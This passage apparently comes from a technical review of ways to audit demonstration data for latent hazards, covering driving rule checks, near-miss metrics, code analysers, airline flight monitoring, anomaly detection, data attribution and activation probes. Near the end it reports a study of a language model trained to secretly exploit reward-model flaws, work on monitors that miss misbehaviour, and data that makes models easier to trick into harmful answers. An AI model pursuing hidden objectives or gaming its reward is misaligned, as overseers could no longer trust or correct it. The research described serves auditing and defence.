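| Driver B, speed | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | |
| Driver B, margin | −3.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 (pass) |

Sorting clips by margin puts the clearest violations first. When the margin is close to zero, the result depends on tracking accuracy. At ten frames a second, a position error of 3 centimetres changes the measured speed by 0.3 m/s, so a car moving at 0.5 m/s can seem to slow to 0.2 m/s for one frame and pass the stop rule. Requiring the stop to last a full second would prevent this, but then one bad frame could make a real stop count as a violation.

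### Missing map features and legal exceptions

If the map has no stop line at the hidden junction, the program never registers a crossing. Driver A then passes the check, because an "if–then" rule counts as satisfied whenever its "if" part is false. An auditor can catch this by counting how often each rule applied, since a city with hundreds of stop signs and no recorded crossings probably has a faulty map. Three of the nine measures that Kurenkov and colleagues used need a map.

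Missing labels can also make lawful driving look illegal. German law generally forbids passing on the right, but allows it in acceleration lanes and in dense traffic. Esterle and colleagues assumed that the map labelled acceleration lanes. If it doesn't, the program will flag every driver who lawfully passes on the right in one. The law also doesn't say how many vehicles make traffic dense, so they set the threshold at eight other vehicles within 20 metres, and the program flags the same manoeuvre if there are only seven.

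Bogdoll and colleagues looked up each car's speed limit by matching the car to the nearest lane centre line. Some lanes had no centre line, so they accepted lines up to 10 metres away. This gave the right limits in the scene they show, but a car could be matched to the wrong road where a slow service road runs beside a main road.

A logical formula can misstate the law it is meant to encode. A Chinese rule permits drivers to turn right at a red light if they don't obstruct anyone. The formula in *ROMAN* (2026) requires a car in that position to start moving within a set time, so a driver who lawfully waits for the green light violates it.

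Even with a correct rule, an auditor who looks only at average compliance can miss a problem. Dagda and colleagues checked an imitation-trained policy against the Highway Code's rule on safe speed. The policy complied 100% of the time in clear weather, on wet roads and on bends, but only 43.6% of the time on icy roads. They note that the demonstrations did not always follow the rules. An auditor could find the same pattern in the demonstrations before training, provided the log records which roads were icy.

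### Measuring how close two road users came

Near-miss measures use physics instead of law. The best known is time to collision. In its simplest form, which assumes that both vehicles keep their speed, *How Does the Driver's Perception Reaction Time Affect the Performances* defines it for one car following another as

$$\text{TTC}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{D}{v_2-v_1} & \text{if } v_2>v_1\\[2mm] \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

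where $D$ is the gap, $v_1$ is the speed of the car in front and $v_2$ is the speed of the car behind. A car doing 20 m/s, 10 metres behind one doing 15 m/s, has a time to collision of 2 seconds. If both cars do 30 m/s with 5 metres between them, the time to collision is infinite, although the second driver would have almost no time to react if the first one braked. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes a new measure for this "blind region".

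Post-encroachment time applies where two paths cross. It is the time between the first road user leaving the crossing point and the second one arriving:

$$\text{PET}=t_{\text{entry, second}}-t_{\text{exit, first}}$$

If a cyclist clears a point at 12.0 seconds and a car reaches it at 13.1 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.1 seconds. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) points out that time to collision can register a pedestrian who stops before crossing the vehicle's path, whereas post-encroachment time can be calculated only if both parties pass through the same point.

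Both measures can be calculated only when a second road user is present, which seriously limits their use for finding latent hazards. If a cyclist is crossing on 1% of approaches to the hidden junction, neither measure has a value for the other 99%, however fast the driver went through.

An auditor can fill that gap by adding an imaginary cyclist. A car at speed $v$, whose driver takes $t$ seconds to react and then brakes at $a$, needs a distance of

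$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With a one-second reaction and braking of 6 m/s², a car rolling at 4 m/s needs 5.3 metres and one creeping at 1 m/s needs 1.1 metres. If the hedge hides the cyclist until the car is 3 metres from the cyclist's path, the first car can't stop in time and the second can. This check would find the rolling stop on an empty road, but only if the map or the video shows where the hedge is.

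### Do near misses predict crashes?

Roads with more near misses tend to have more crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, detected through Google's Android Auto, with about ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Road segments with more hard braking had higher crash rates, even after adjusting for road type, ramps and number of lanes. Judging by the model's coefficients, though, doubling the hard-braking rate went with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only about 1% more in California. The result also concerns places rather than individual actions, since a badly designed merge makes careful drivers brake hard too.

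Researchers disagree more sharply about individual events, such as near misses. The 100-Car study, which recorded a year of everyday driving in the United States, captured 69 crashes and 761 near misses. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) reports that a 2010 analysis of these events found that crashes and near misses seemed to have similar causes and that their frequencies were strongly related. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, uses the same analysis to argue that near misses are a poor guide to serious crashes.

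| Comparison in the 100-Car study | Crashes | Near misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only one vehicle involved | 54% | 8% |
| Driver reacted to the danger | 66% | 95% |
| Light traffic | 59% | 32% |

Crashes and near misses happened in almost identical weather, but the events that triggered them were only weakly correlated (0.18). People's reactions also differed between the two, partly because of how near misses are defined. McClafferty and Walker count an event as a near miss only if somebody had to take rapid evasive action. This excludes cases where nobody noticed the danger and luck prevented the crash, which is how latent hazards often end.

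Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, raise a more basic objection. Researchers usually score an event by its lowest time to collision, but they can identify that value only after the danger has passed, so the score describes a successful escape rather than the start of a crash. They recommend using the time to collision at the moment somebody begins to react, although this also fails when nobody reacts.

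More recent work is somewhat more favourable. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) had people rate the severity of 2,000 near misses from the SHRP 2 driving study. It supports using near misses to study moderate and severe events but leaves extreme crashes to future research.

Limits that work on one dataset may not work on another. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested several measures as collision warnings, including time advantage, a predicted version of post-encroachment time. When time advantage had to catch at least 90% of dangerous events, 98% of its warnings were right on the 100-Car data but only 76% on SHRP 2. Both figures would be far lower in an ordinary log. The 100-Car test used more dangerous sequences than safe ones, and the researchers excluded any safe sequence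 with braking above 1.5 m/s², which removed many doubtful cases.

Some researchers use near misses to estimate the probability of a crash. They fit a curve to the most extreme values, such as the shortest times to collision, and extend it to the point of impact, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes. This assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses, which Knipling disputes. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied this kind of analysis to the 100-Car data and found a severe discrepancy for near misses in which the car almost hit the one in front.

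*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that these measures are reliable for ranking events by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. The same seems true when auditing demonstration data. A low time to collision is a good reason to watch a clip early in the audit, but a log without low values could still contain thousands of rolling stops.

### Following untrusted data through code

A static analyser examines code without running it. To find the joined database query described earlier, it works through four steps:

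1. It marks text that a user types into the search box as untrusted. This is the source.
2. It follows that text through the program, from one variable or function to the next, until the text becomes part of a query.
3. It checks whether the query reaches an operation that could do damage, such as the command that runs it on the database. This is the sink.
4. It raises an alert unless the text passed through a recognised safeguard on the way.

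The analyser relies on lists of sources, sinks and safeguards. It misses flaws that start from an unlisted source, and it raises false alarms when a project uses its own safeguard that isn't on the list.

A plain text search can find some hazards, such as `verify=False`, which switches off certificate checks. Others are much harder to detect. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) explains that CodeQL, a widely used analyser, can miss flaws that depend on the exact path a program takes, particular values or what happens while it runs. A weakened test is valid code with no dangerous data flow for an analyser to detect, and an analyser that reads only the finished code will miss a deletion made without a backup.

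Recent benchmarks show that code analysers miss many vulnerabilities. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) and *QLCoder* (2025) tested CodeQL on known vulnerabilities. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human review of AI-written code.

| Source | Analyser | Flaws found | Alerts that were right |
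| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* | CodeQL | 28% | 63% |
| *QLCoder* | CodeQL | 20% | 6% |
| *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* | CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* | Semgrep | 54% | 52% |

A code analyser can estimate the overall rate of vulnerable code accurately while misclassifying many individual samples. In the human-review study, Semgrep flagged 40% of the samples and reviewers judged 39% vulnerable, but the two agreed on only 65% of individual samples. A developer who deleted the flagged samples would keep nearly half of the vulnerable ones.

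In a harder test, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026, *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*) ran CodeQL, Semgrep and a third analyser, Infer, on 20,000 vulnerable and repaired versions of C and C++ code. They counted the alerts in the files that each repair had changed. If the analysers were detecting the flaws, the vulnerable versions should have had more alerts. But with ties split evenly, a vulnerable version had more alerts than a repaired one only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

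In one of their examples, CodeQL raised an overflow warning in a vulnerable version of HAProxy, a program that manages web traffic. It raised the same warning in the repaired version, because the repair dealt with an empty message header and didn't change the flagged line. The scoring rule counted the first warning as a success even though it had nothing to do with the vulnerability.

A clean result may also mean that the analyser didn't process all the code. In 79% of Semgrep's cases, the log contained parsing errors or timeouts even though the run reported success. The problem could be worse for coding traces, which often contain fragments of unfinished programs.

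Analysers do much better with rules written for the exact flaws in question. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* used 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of them written for its test scenarios. When the researchers checked 40 results by hand, they disagreed with three.

Language models can help write such rules. *QLCoder* has a model write a CodeQL query for a known vulnerability. About half of its queries found the vulnerability and raised no false alarm on the repaired version. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, reviewed 500 false alarms from CodeQL's ten noisiest Java queries. In 37% of them, the analyser had missed a check or safeguard in the code, and in 29% the flagged code ran somewhere harmless, such as in a test.

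They then rewrote the queries to recognise these patterns. The new queries removed 82% of the reviewed false alarms but only 16% of all results, because many safeguards were specific to one project. The new queries also no longer detected one of the eight real vulnerabilities. Coding agents successfully adapted the queries to new projects more than half the time with the rewritten queries as templates, and 28% of the time without them. Each rewritten query is a fixed piece of code, so an auditor can read and rerun it, which is harder with a model's verdict on a single alert.

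### How airlines check routine flights

Airlines have the longest experience of searching ordinary work for hazards. British airlines began analysing recordings of routine flights in the 1960s. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, now requires airlines that fly aeroplanes heavier than 27 tonnes to run such programmes.

An aircraft's onboard recorder stores hundreds of measurements, including speed, height, engine power and the position of the controls. After the flight, software searches them for exceedances, which are values past the limit for that phase of the flight. One common limit is a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before landing. Analysts first rule out sensor faults, then grade the event and look for patterns across crews, airports and aircraft types. If many crews descend too steeply at one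 airport, the airline may change its training or ask air traffic controllers to change the approach.

These programmes have found unsafe practices that nearly always end well. One is landing from an unstable approach, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or descending too steeply close to the ground. Standard procedure is to abandon the landing and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety body, estimates that about 3 to 4% of all approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in about 97% of those. Like the rolling stop, the practice is rare overall, but people almost always do it when the situation arises. Airlines have known this for years, so finding an unsafe practice doesn't guarantee that people will stop it. Flying has become much safer since the 1960s, but it is hard to tell how much monitoring contributed because aircraft, training and air traffic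 control also improved.

Pilots accept this scrutiny because of strong protections. Under ICAO's standards, the programmes must be non-punitive and protect the sources of the data. Airlines typically remove names from the records, and only a trusted "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, can trace a flight back to its crew. In the United States, the aviation regulator may not use data from an approved programme to penalise an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

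The gatekeeper can also ask the crew what happened. A recording might show a steep descent but not that a controller kept the aircraft high until the last minute. Driving logs and treatment records also leave out this kind of explanation. A developer who gave drivers or doctors similar protection could ask them about a flagged record soon afterwards, while they still remembered their reasons.

### Hazards without a rule

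Written checks are the best tool for a rare hazard that somebody has already identified. An auditor looking for drivers who pass stopped school buses could run a reliable rule over the whole log and review only the flagged clips, instead of watching some 430,000 random clips to see one case.

Written rules, code analysers and physical models can't find a hazard that nobody has specified, and a clean report doesn't show what was left unchecked. The 2021 CodeQL queries that Tang and colleagues used had no check for "use after free", a serious flaw in which a program uses memory it has already released. The 2024 set included one. A developer using the 2021 set could have received a clean report on code full of this flaw.

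Once a hazard is known, an auditor can write a rule for it and check old records as well as new ones, provided the records contain the information needed to apply it. After the Austin incidents, for example, a developer might want to search earlier logs for cars passing stopped school buses. The common format that Kurenkov and colleagues used for their four datasets stores each road user's position, speed, size and category, but has no entry for flashing lights or an extended stop arm. With logs in that format, the developer would have to go back to the original video, if it still existed.

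## What can learned detectors and data attribution find?

Learned methods don't need a written rule for each hazard. They identify bad records using the other records, or a model trained on them, so they might find a practice that nobody has named. Each method still relies on an assumption about how unsafe records differ from safe ones, and latent hazards often violate it.

### Records unlike the rest

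Anomaly detection flags records that differ from most of the others. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, describe a detector of this kind called Behavior Cloning for Error Detection, or BED. It trains a policy on all the demonstrations and, at the same time, learns a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each one. In its simplest form it minimises

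$$\sum_i w_i E_i(\theta) + k\Big(m|D|-\sum_i w_i\Big)^2$$

Here $E_i(\theta)$ is the policy's average squared error in predicting the actions in demonstration $i$, $|D|$ is the number of demonstrations, and $m$ is the share of them that the auditor believes are correct. The first term lowers the weight of demonstrations that the policy predicts badly. The second term, with strength $k$, stops the weights from all falling to zero. As a demonstration loses weight, the policy fits it less closely, so its error grows and its weight falls further. Finally, BED rounds each weight to 1 (keep) or 0 (discard). The full version also penalises demonstrations whose path differs from the typical one.

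Sojib and Begum assume that correct demonstrations outnumber faulty ones and resemble each other more than faulty ones do. To test the method, they recruited 15 people with no robotics experience to steer a robot arm with a phone app. The resulting dataset has 1,200 demonstrations of five tasks, such as lifting a block and closing a drawer. In the main test, 20% of the demonstrations for each task were faulty. The table adds up the results for the five tasks.

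| Fault | Faulty demonstrations that BED kept |
| --- | --- |
| The person struggled with the controls but finished the task | 8 of 104 (8%) |
| The person failed the task by accident | 15 of 104 (14%) |
| The person failed the task on purpose | 27 of 104 (26%) |

Removing the demonstrations that BED flagged improved the trained policies. When the training data contained accidental failures, this filtering raised the success rate of the policy for closing a drawer from 0% to 100%.

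The deliberate failures most resemble latent hazards, because skilled people made most of them with smooth, efficient movements. Sojib and Begum say this is why BED missed more of them. The accidental faults may also have been easier to find than they would be in practice. Sojib recorded the correct demonstrations for four of the five tasks, while novices made the accidental faults, so BED may partly have learned to recognise one person's movements. Sojib also recorded the deliberate failures for the simulated tasks. BED missed none of the 20 in the block-lifting task, but 13 of the 30 in the can-moving task.

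None of these faults was rare. In a further test on the can task, Sojib and Begum varied the share of faulty demonstrations from 10% to 40% without giving BED that share. BED missed 5 of the 15 faulty demonstrations at 10%, and no more than one at any higher share. If the auditor supplies a share that is too high, BED discards good demonstrations to reach it. When it had to discard 30 of 150 demonstrations and only 15 were faulty, it found 14 of them, so about 16 of the demonstrations it discarded must have been good.

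### Why a shared habit looks normal

Suppose an auditor runs BED on the 2,000 clips of hidden junctions, where 60% of drivers roll through at 4 m/s and the other 40% stop. The auditor sets $m$ to 60%. The policy starts near the average speed, 2.4 m/s, so its squared error is 2.56 for a rolling stop and 5.76 for a full stop. BED lowers the weights of the full stops, the policy's speed rises towards 4 m/s, and the gap in error widens. BED eventually discards all 800 full stops. Deleting them would raise the rate of rolling stops at hidden junctions from 60% to 100%.

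A detector that rewards consistency will favour whatever most people do in a situation, safe or not. There are still good reasons to filter for consistency. Belkhale and colleagues found that in several datasets recorded by people, less consistent actions often went with worse policies.

What a detector flags depends on which records it compares. Rolling stops make up only 3% of all 40,000 clips of stop signs, so they could stand out in that group, provided the detector doesn't treat hidden junctions separately. Drivers who illegally pass a stopped school bus are unusual among clips of stopped buses, at 0.7%, but in the whole log, driving past a stationary vehicle is ordinary and stopping for one with a clear lane ahead looks strange. An auditor should therefore run the detector on both broad and narrow groups, and look at the records it rates as typical as well as the ones it flags.

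### Telling failures from harmless surprises

Many anomalies are harmless. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a detector that gave worse scores to robot runs that succeeded but were slow or jerky in unfamiliar conditions. On the road, a detector like this might flag a driver who inches carefully past a blind corner.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, try to remove such false alarms. Their system, FIDeL, watches a policy as it runs:

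1. Beforehand, it divides the images in expert demonstrations into patches and stores the typical appearance of each patch at each moment of the task.
2. It compares each new image with the stored ones by finding the cheapest way to match up their patches. The cost of the best match is the anomaly score.
3. It flags the image if enough patches exceed limits calculated from other expert demonstrations.
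4. It gives a vision-language model, which can read both images and text, a description of the task, the flagged image, a matching expert image and a map of the unusual patches. The model decides whether the anomaly is a failure.

Rolland and colleagues tested the anomaly score on ten household and industrial tasks. It ranked a random anomalous image above a random normal one 70.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a separate soldering task, it did so 86.7% of the time. With the vision-language filter added, FIDeL caught 85.8% of failures but also flagged 25.2% of images without a failure, which would be far too many false alarms in a search of a million clips. The filter also caused a few additional misses.

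FIDeL treats the expert demonstrations as normal, so if they contain a latent hazard, a policy that copies it will look normal too. To audit data with FIDeL, a developer would have to build its memory from a separate set of demonstrations that someone had already checked. Rolland and colleagues also acknowledge that FIDeL can miss faults that depend on the order of events. For example, as a car crosses a stop line, the camera image looks much the same whether or not the car stopped a second earlier.

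### Estimating what one demonstration changes

Data attribution estimates how much each training record contributed to something the trained policy does. The direct way to find out would be to remove the record, train again and compare the two policies, but doing this a million times would cost too much. An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, write it as

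$$\Psi(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

The rightmost factor, $\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$, is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss on record $z$ fastest. Multiplying it by $-H^{-1}$ gives the shift in the trained parameters if $z$ counted slightly more in training. $H$ measures how sharply the total training loss curves, and the parameters move less where it curves more sharply. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(\theta)$ then converts that shift into a change in $f$, which can be any smooth measure of the policy. With $n$ records, removing $z$ changes $f$ by about $-\Psi(z)/n$.

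As a worked example, suppose the policy at the hidden junction has a single parameter, its crossing speed $v$. Fitting it to the 2,000 clips by minimising squared error gives 2.4 m/s. For a clip with a recorded speed of 4 m/s, the gradient of the loss is $2(2.4-4) = -3.2$, and $H$ is 2. Giving that clip more weight therefore raises $v$ at a rate of 1.6, and removing it lowers $v$ by $1.6/2{,}000$, or 0.0008 m/s. The next table shows the effect on two choices of $f$: the time the car takes to cross eight metres of road, and the distance it needs to stop with a one-second reaction time and braking of 6 m/s².

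| Effect of removing one clip | Rolling stop | Full stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing speed | −0.0008 m/s | +0.0012 m/s |
| Time to cross | +1.1 milliseconds | −1.7 milliseconds |
| Stopping distance | −1.1 millimetres | +1.7 millimetres |

An auditor who judges the policy by how quickly it gets across would conclude that the rolling-stop clip is valuable and the full-stop clip is harmful. Judging by stopping distance would reverse both conclusions. Attribution can't show which measure is right, because the auditor has to choose the measure $f$ before calculating it.

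The example also shows that attribution can underestimate the effect of a shared habit. Each rolling stop has a tiny effect because 1,199 other clips show the same behavior. Adding up the individual estimates suggests that removing all 1,200 would lower the speed to 1.44 m/s, but it would actually fall to zero because the remaining clips are all full stops. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that scoring demonstrations one at a time ignores how they interact.

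### What happens when the score is task success

CUPID applies influence functions to robot demonstrations. Agia and colleagues run the trained policy a number of times and give each run $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of +1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimate how much each demonstration $\xi$ contributed to the actions in those runs:

$$\hat\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

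Here, $m$ is the number of runs, $H$ is their length, and $\Psi_a$ is the influence of one recorded action on the probability of one action in a run. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it made the actions in failed runs more likely.

One experiment in the CUPID paper resembles a latent hazard. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, either by sliding it or by picking it up. Both methods worked in the demonstrations, two thirds of which showed sliding. Before testing, the team changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the data it selected succeeded 84–88% of the time. Selecting data by demonstration quality scores worked much worse, because the picking-up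 demonstrations were more varied and so received lower scores.

CUPID could find this fault because the fault ruined every run. It used 25 runs on the real robot and 100 in simulation. If a driving policy made 60 rolling stops in 100 runs, and one in 10,000 led to a collision, there would be a 0.6% chance of seeing any collision. Without a collision, every run counts as a success whether the car rolled or stopped. Clips of rolling stops and clips of full stops would then have no true effect on the success rate, and their scores would differ mostly by chance. If the test has a time limit that cautious runs occasionally miss, the clips of rolling stops will rank as more valuable.

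Newer systems need less computation but keep the same target. The original method needed heavy computation even for small policies. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut the processor time for a robot model with billions of parameters from about 8,055 to 26 hours, and scored demonstrations for 50 tasks together. In simulation, training on the best-scoring half of the data raised average success from 29.4% to 30.3%. On six real-robot tasks, training on two thirds of the data gave 68% success, compared with 60% for all of it, but the difference is 12 successes in 150 trials and could be due to chance. Like the original, *ATHENA* scores each run +1 or −1 on the task alone.

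Developers are starting to use these scores to decide what to record as well as what to delete. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and Yelandur, 2026) uses attribution to choose which demonstrations people should collect next, and *TUCO* (2026) uses it to choose simulated demonstrations to mix with real ones. If demonstrations of a shortcut score highly, the developer could end up asking people for more of them.

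### Aiming the score at safety

The formula works with a safety measure in place of task success. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, set $f$ to

$$\sum_t\sum_k \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta g_k(x_t)}\big)$$

where $g_k(x_t)$ is positive when the system breaks safety limit $k$ at time $t$. The sum is close to zero while the system stays well inside its limits. It starts to rise before the system breaks one, so a close approach counts even if nothing goes wrong. The constant $\beta$ sets how near the limit that happens.

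They tested it on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and regulating the temperature of a building, with 100 demonstrations each. They planted faulty demonstrations and measured how often a random faulty one ranked above a random good one. The results below are for datasets with 10% faulty demonstrations.

| Task | $f$ = prediction error | $f$ = safety measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
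| Pole balancing | 63% | 72% |
| Pendulum | 63% | 93% |
| Lunar landing | 68% | 72% |
| Quadrotor | 33% | 53% |
| Building temperature | 50% | 75% |
| Chemical reactor | 33% | 57% |

The safety measure did better on all six tasks, though on two of them it was barely better than guessing. Each figure is an average of only three repetitions, and some varied enormously from one repetition to the next. A combined score that also tracked how errors build up over time was perfect on the pendulum with 10% faults but fell to 53% with 15%. The policies were small and the faults were common and planted, so these results are better evidence for the choice of target than for the method's accuracy on real data.

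Li, Li and Chen (2026), from the same group, also tried this on a network that predicts how dangerous a robot's next move is. In *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, they scored the network's training samples by their effect on high-risk predictions and removed the worst 10%. Prediction error fell by 35.6%, and the robot crossed a field of 16 obstacles without a collision, compared with three collisions with the original network. The samples came from a simulator, so the result shows that attribution can find noisy data near a safety limit, which is easier than finding a person's bad habit.

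For the rolling stop, the safety measure has to register danger on an empty road, so a limit on the distance to other vehicles wouldn't work. The stopping-distance check would, because it includes an imaginary cyclist, and attribution could then list the clips that led the policy to arrive too fast. The auditor has to identify the hazard first, but attribution can then find records that a rule might miss, such as clips of other junctions that also led the policy to keep rolling.

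### Models that read the records

A language or video model can compare each record with a written standard, such as the three criteria for the critical view of safety or an instruction to look for deletions without a backup. Unlike a fixed rule, the model can take account of circumstances that nobody specified in advance, such as a broken-down van blocking the lane.

This flexibility makes its verdicts harder to trust. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and found that verdicts which take fewer resources and can be made more often reveal less about the task. Human judgments best reflect what the task was meant to achieve, but they take the most resources. A trained model can judge every moment of every record, but its accuracy depends on how well it generalises to material unlike its training data.

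An auditor needs to know how many hazards a reader misses and how many of its flags are false, but studies often report only one of these. For example, Tang, Chen and colleagues checked the complaints that a language model found in coding sessions, which measured its false alarms but not its misses. Misses can be very common, as with the judge in *Catching One in Five*. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) is designed to test both kinds of error by pairing a harmless response with a misbehaving one for each request. Because half of its test cases contain misbehavior, a reader that did well on them could still produce mostly false flags in a log where only 0.12% of clips are unsafe.

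In surgical video, a model must also find the moment before each cut. If it found that moment 65% of the time, as often as the Versius phase labels are right, and then judged the critical view correctly 90% of the time, it would get both steps right for about 59% of cuts. Surgeons and residents often disagree about the critical view, so a model that closely matches one group could appear to make many mistakes when scored against the other.

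The wording of questions about driving video probably matters a great deal. A model that learned about driving from people who roll through stop signs may label a rolling stop as safe. It is better to ask the model what the video shows, such as how far along the crossing road the camera can see, and to take the speed from the log. The auditor can then check each answer and use the written standard to decide what counts as unsafe.

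### Signals inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions in these activations that correspond to traits. They compared the model's activations when a prompt told it to show a trait with those when a prompt told it to suppress the trait. They did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts. Adding one of the directions to the activations makes the model show more of the trait, and subtracting it makes the model show less.

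A direction can also predict what a training example will do. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score that Chen and colleagues used as

$$v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

where $v$ is the trait's direction, $a(x,y)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ with the training answer $y$, and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given by itself. A high score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer does. The subtraction matters because an answer that the model would have given anyway teaches it little.

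Chen and colleagues found that the score identified some examples in real chat data that a language model reading the text had not flagged. Some were requests for romantic role-play, which pushed the model towards sycophancy. In others, the reply answered a question that was too vague to answer, which encouraged hallucination. Such a reply does not look harmful when a judge reads it in isolation.

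Two later studies also found effects that weren't apparent from the text. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried to predict a model's behaviour before training it. In one task, training raised the rate of a hidden behaviour to 63.4%. Checks of the data's keywords and meaning predicted 0%, while a method based on activations predicted 23.2%, which was far too low but still a warning. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared influence functions with a rubric that scored how wrong and how assertive each piece of advice was. Filtering by influence changed the trained models' misalignment more than filtering by the rubric did. But the study could not explain what made examples influential, and the most influential ones differed between models, so an audit based on one model may not carry over to another.

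Even ordinary data can have this effect. *DataShield* (2026) ranked harmless-looking training examples by how strongly they shifted a model towards complying with requests. Two models became much easier to trick into harmful answers after training on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples, while training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked preserved their safety.

Kowal and colleagues compared these scores with influence functions on four datasets in which half the examples were bad. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and measured the trait. The activation scores worked well when the bad examples resembled the trait, as with extreme opinions and the evil direction. They worked much worse for mistakes in maths problems, where the simplest version sometimes failed completely. An influence function with the trait's direction as its target did best overall, but it took 1,170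 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 57 for the simplest activation score. At those speeds, a million examples would take about two weeks with the influence function and 16 hours with the activation score.

They also tested a real collection of conversations written by people, 2–3% of which were toxic. Training on all of it raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the simplest activation score ranked safest raised it to 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. This is the best evidence here on faults that are both natural and fairly rare, although the smaller amount of training may account for some of the improvement. Toxic messages are also much easier to recognise than a latent hazard.

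A trait like evil is a poor description of most unsafe practices. When Kowal and colleagues trained a model on data that was half insecure code, its evil score stayed near 1, so that score is weak evidence of whether the model had learned to write insecure code. An auditor would need a direction for the practice itself, and would have to check it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) checks its sycophancy direction by confirming that it can both increase and reduce the behaviour before using it to measure training data.

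Training a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on confirmed examples of the practice can give a more specific direction. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) is encouraging for rare faults, but it tests only cases where the model has already learned to recognize the relevant fact, such as whether an email is spam. A driving model may never have learned that a hedge makes a rolling stop dangerous, so its activations may contain nothing for a probe to find.

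### What access to the training data adds

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods together in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and did not find it.

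The exercise supports giving auditors access to the data, but it can't show how much the data contributed, because the successful teams also had the weights. The fault was also planted, and the training data contained documents describing the flaws that the model later exploited, so a team could find an explanation of the behaviour by searching for the right words. A driving log contains no such explanation of a rolling stop, so an auditor with the same access would have a harder search.

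| Method | What it needs | What it can find | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anomaly detection | Mostly sound records, or a trusted set for comparison | Clumsy, failed or unusual actions | Habits that most people share in the situation; harmless oddities |
| Data attribution | A trained policy, heavy computation and a measure to score it by | Records behind a known fault in the policy | Harms too rare to appear in test runs; shortcuts that help the task |
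| Language or video models | A written standard and checked examples to measure errors | Practices that depend on context | Facts missing from the record; habits the model considers normal |
| Activation scores | Access to the model's internals and a tested direction for the trait | Examples that shift behaviour although their text looks harmless | Practices unrelated to the trait; situations the model doesn't understand |

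## Can testing the trained policy reveal hazards that the data audit missed?

A developer can put the trained policy into a situation that nobody searched for in the log and watch what it does. This can also reveal habits that spread during training, such as rolling through junctions where the human drivers stopped. A test exposes an inherited hazard only if it includes a situation that triggers the unsafe act and scores that act as a fault. Many common driving tests don't meet both conditions.

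### Scoring a policy by its likeness to people

The simplest test holds back some clips from training and measures how far the policy's planned path is from the path the driver took. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests cannot observe traffic violations, because the policy never drives. They also treat the driver's path as correct, so if the driver did something unsafe and the policy has learned to do the same, the policy earns a good score.

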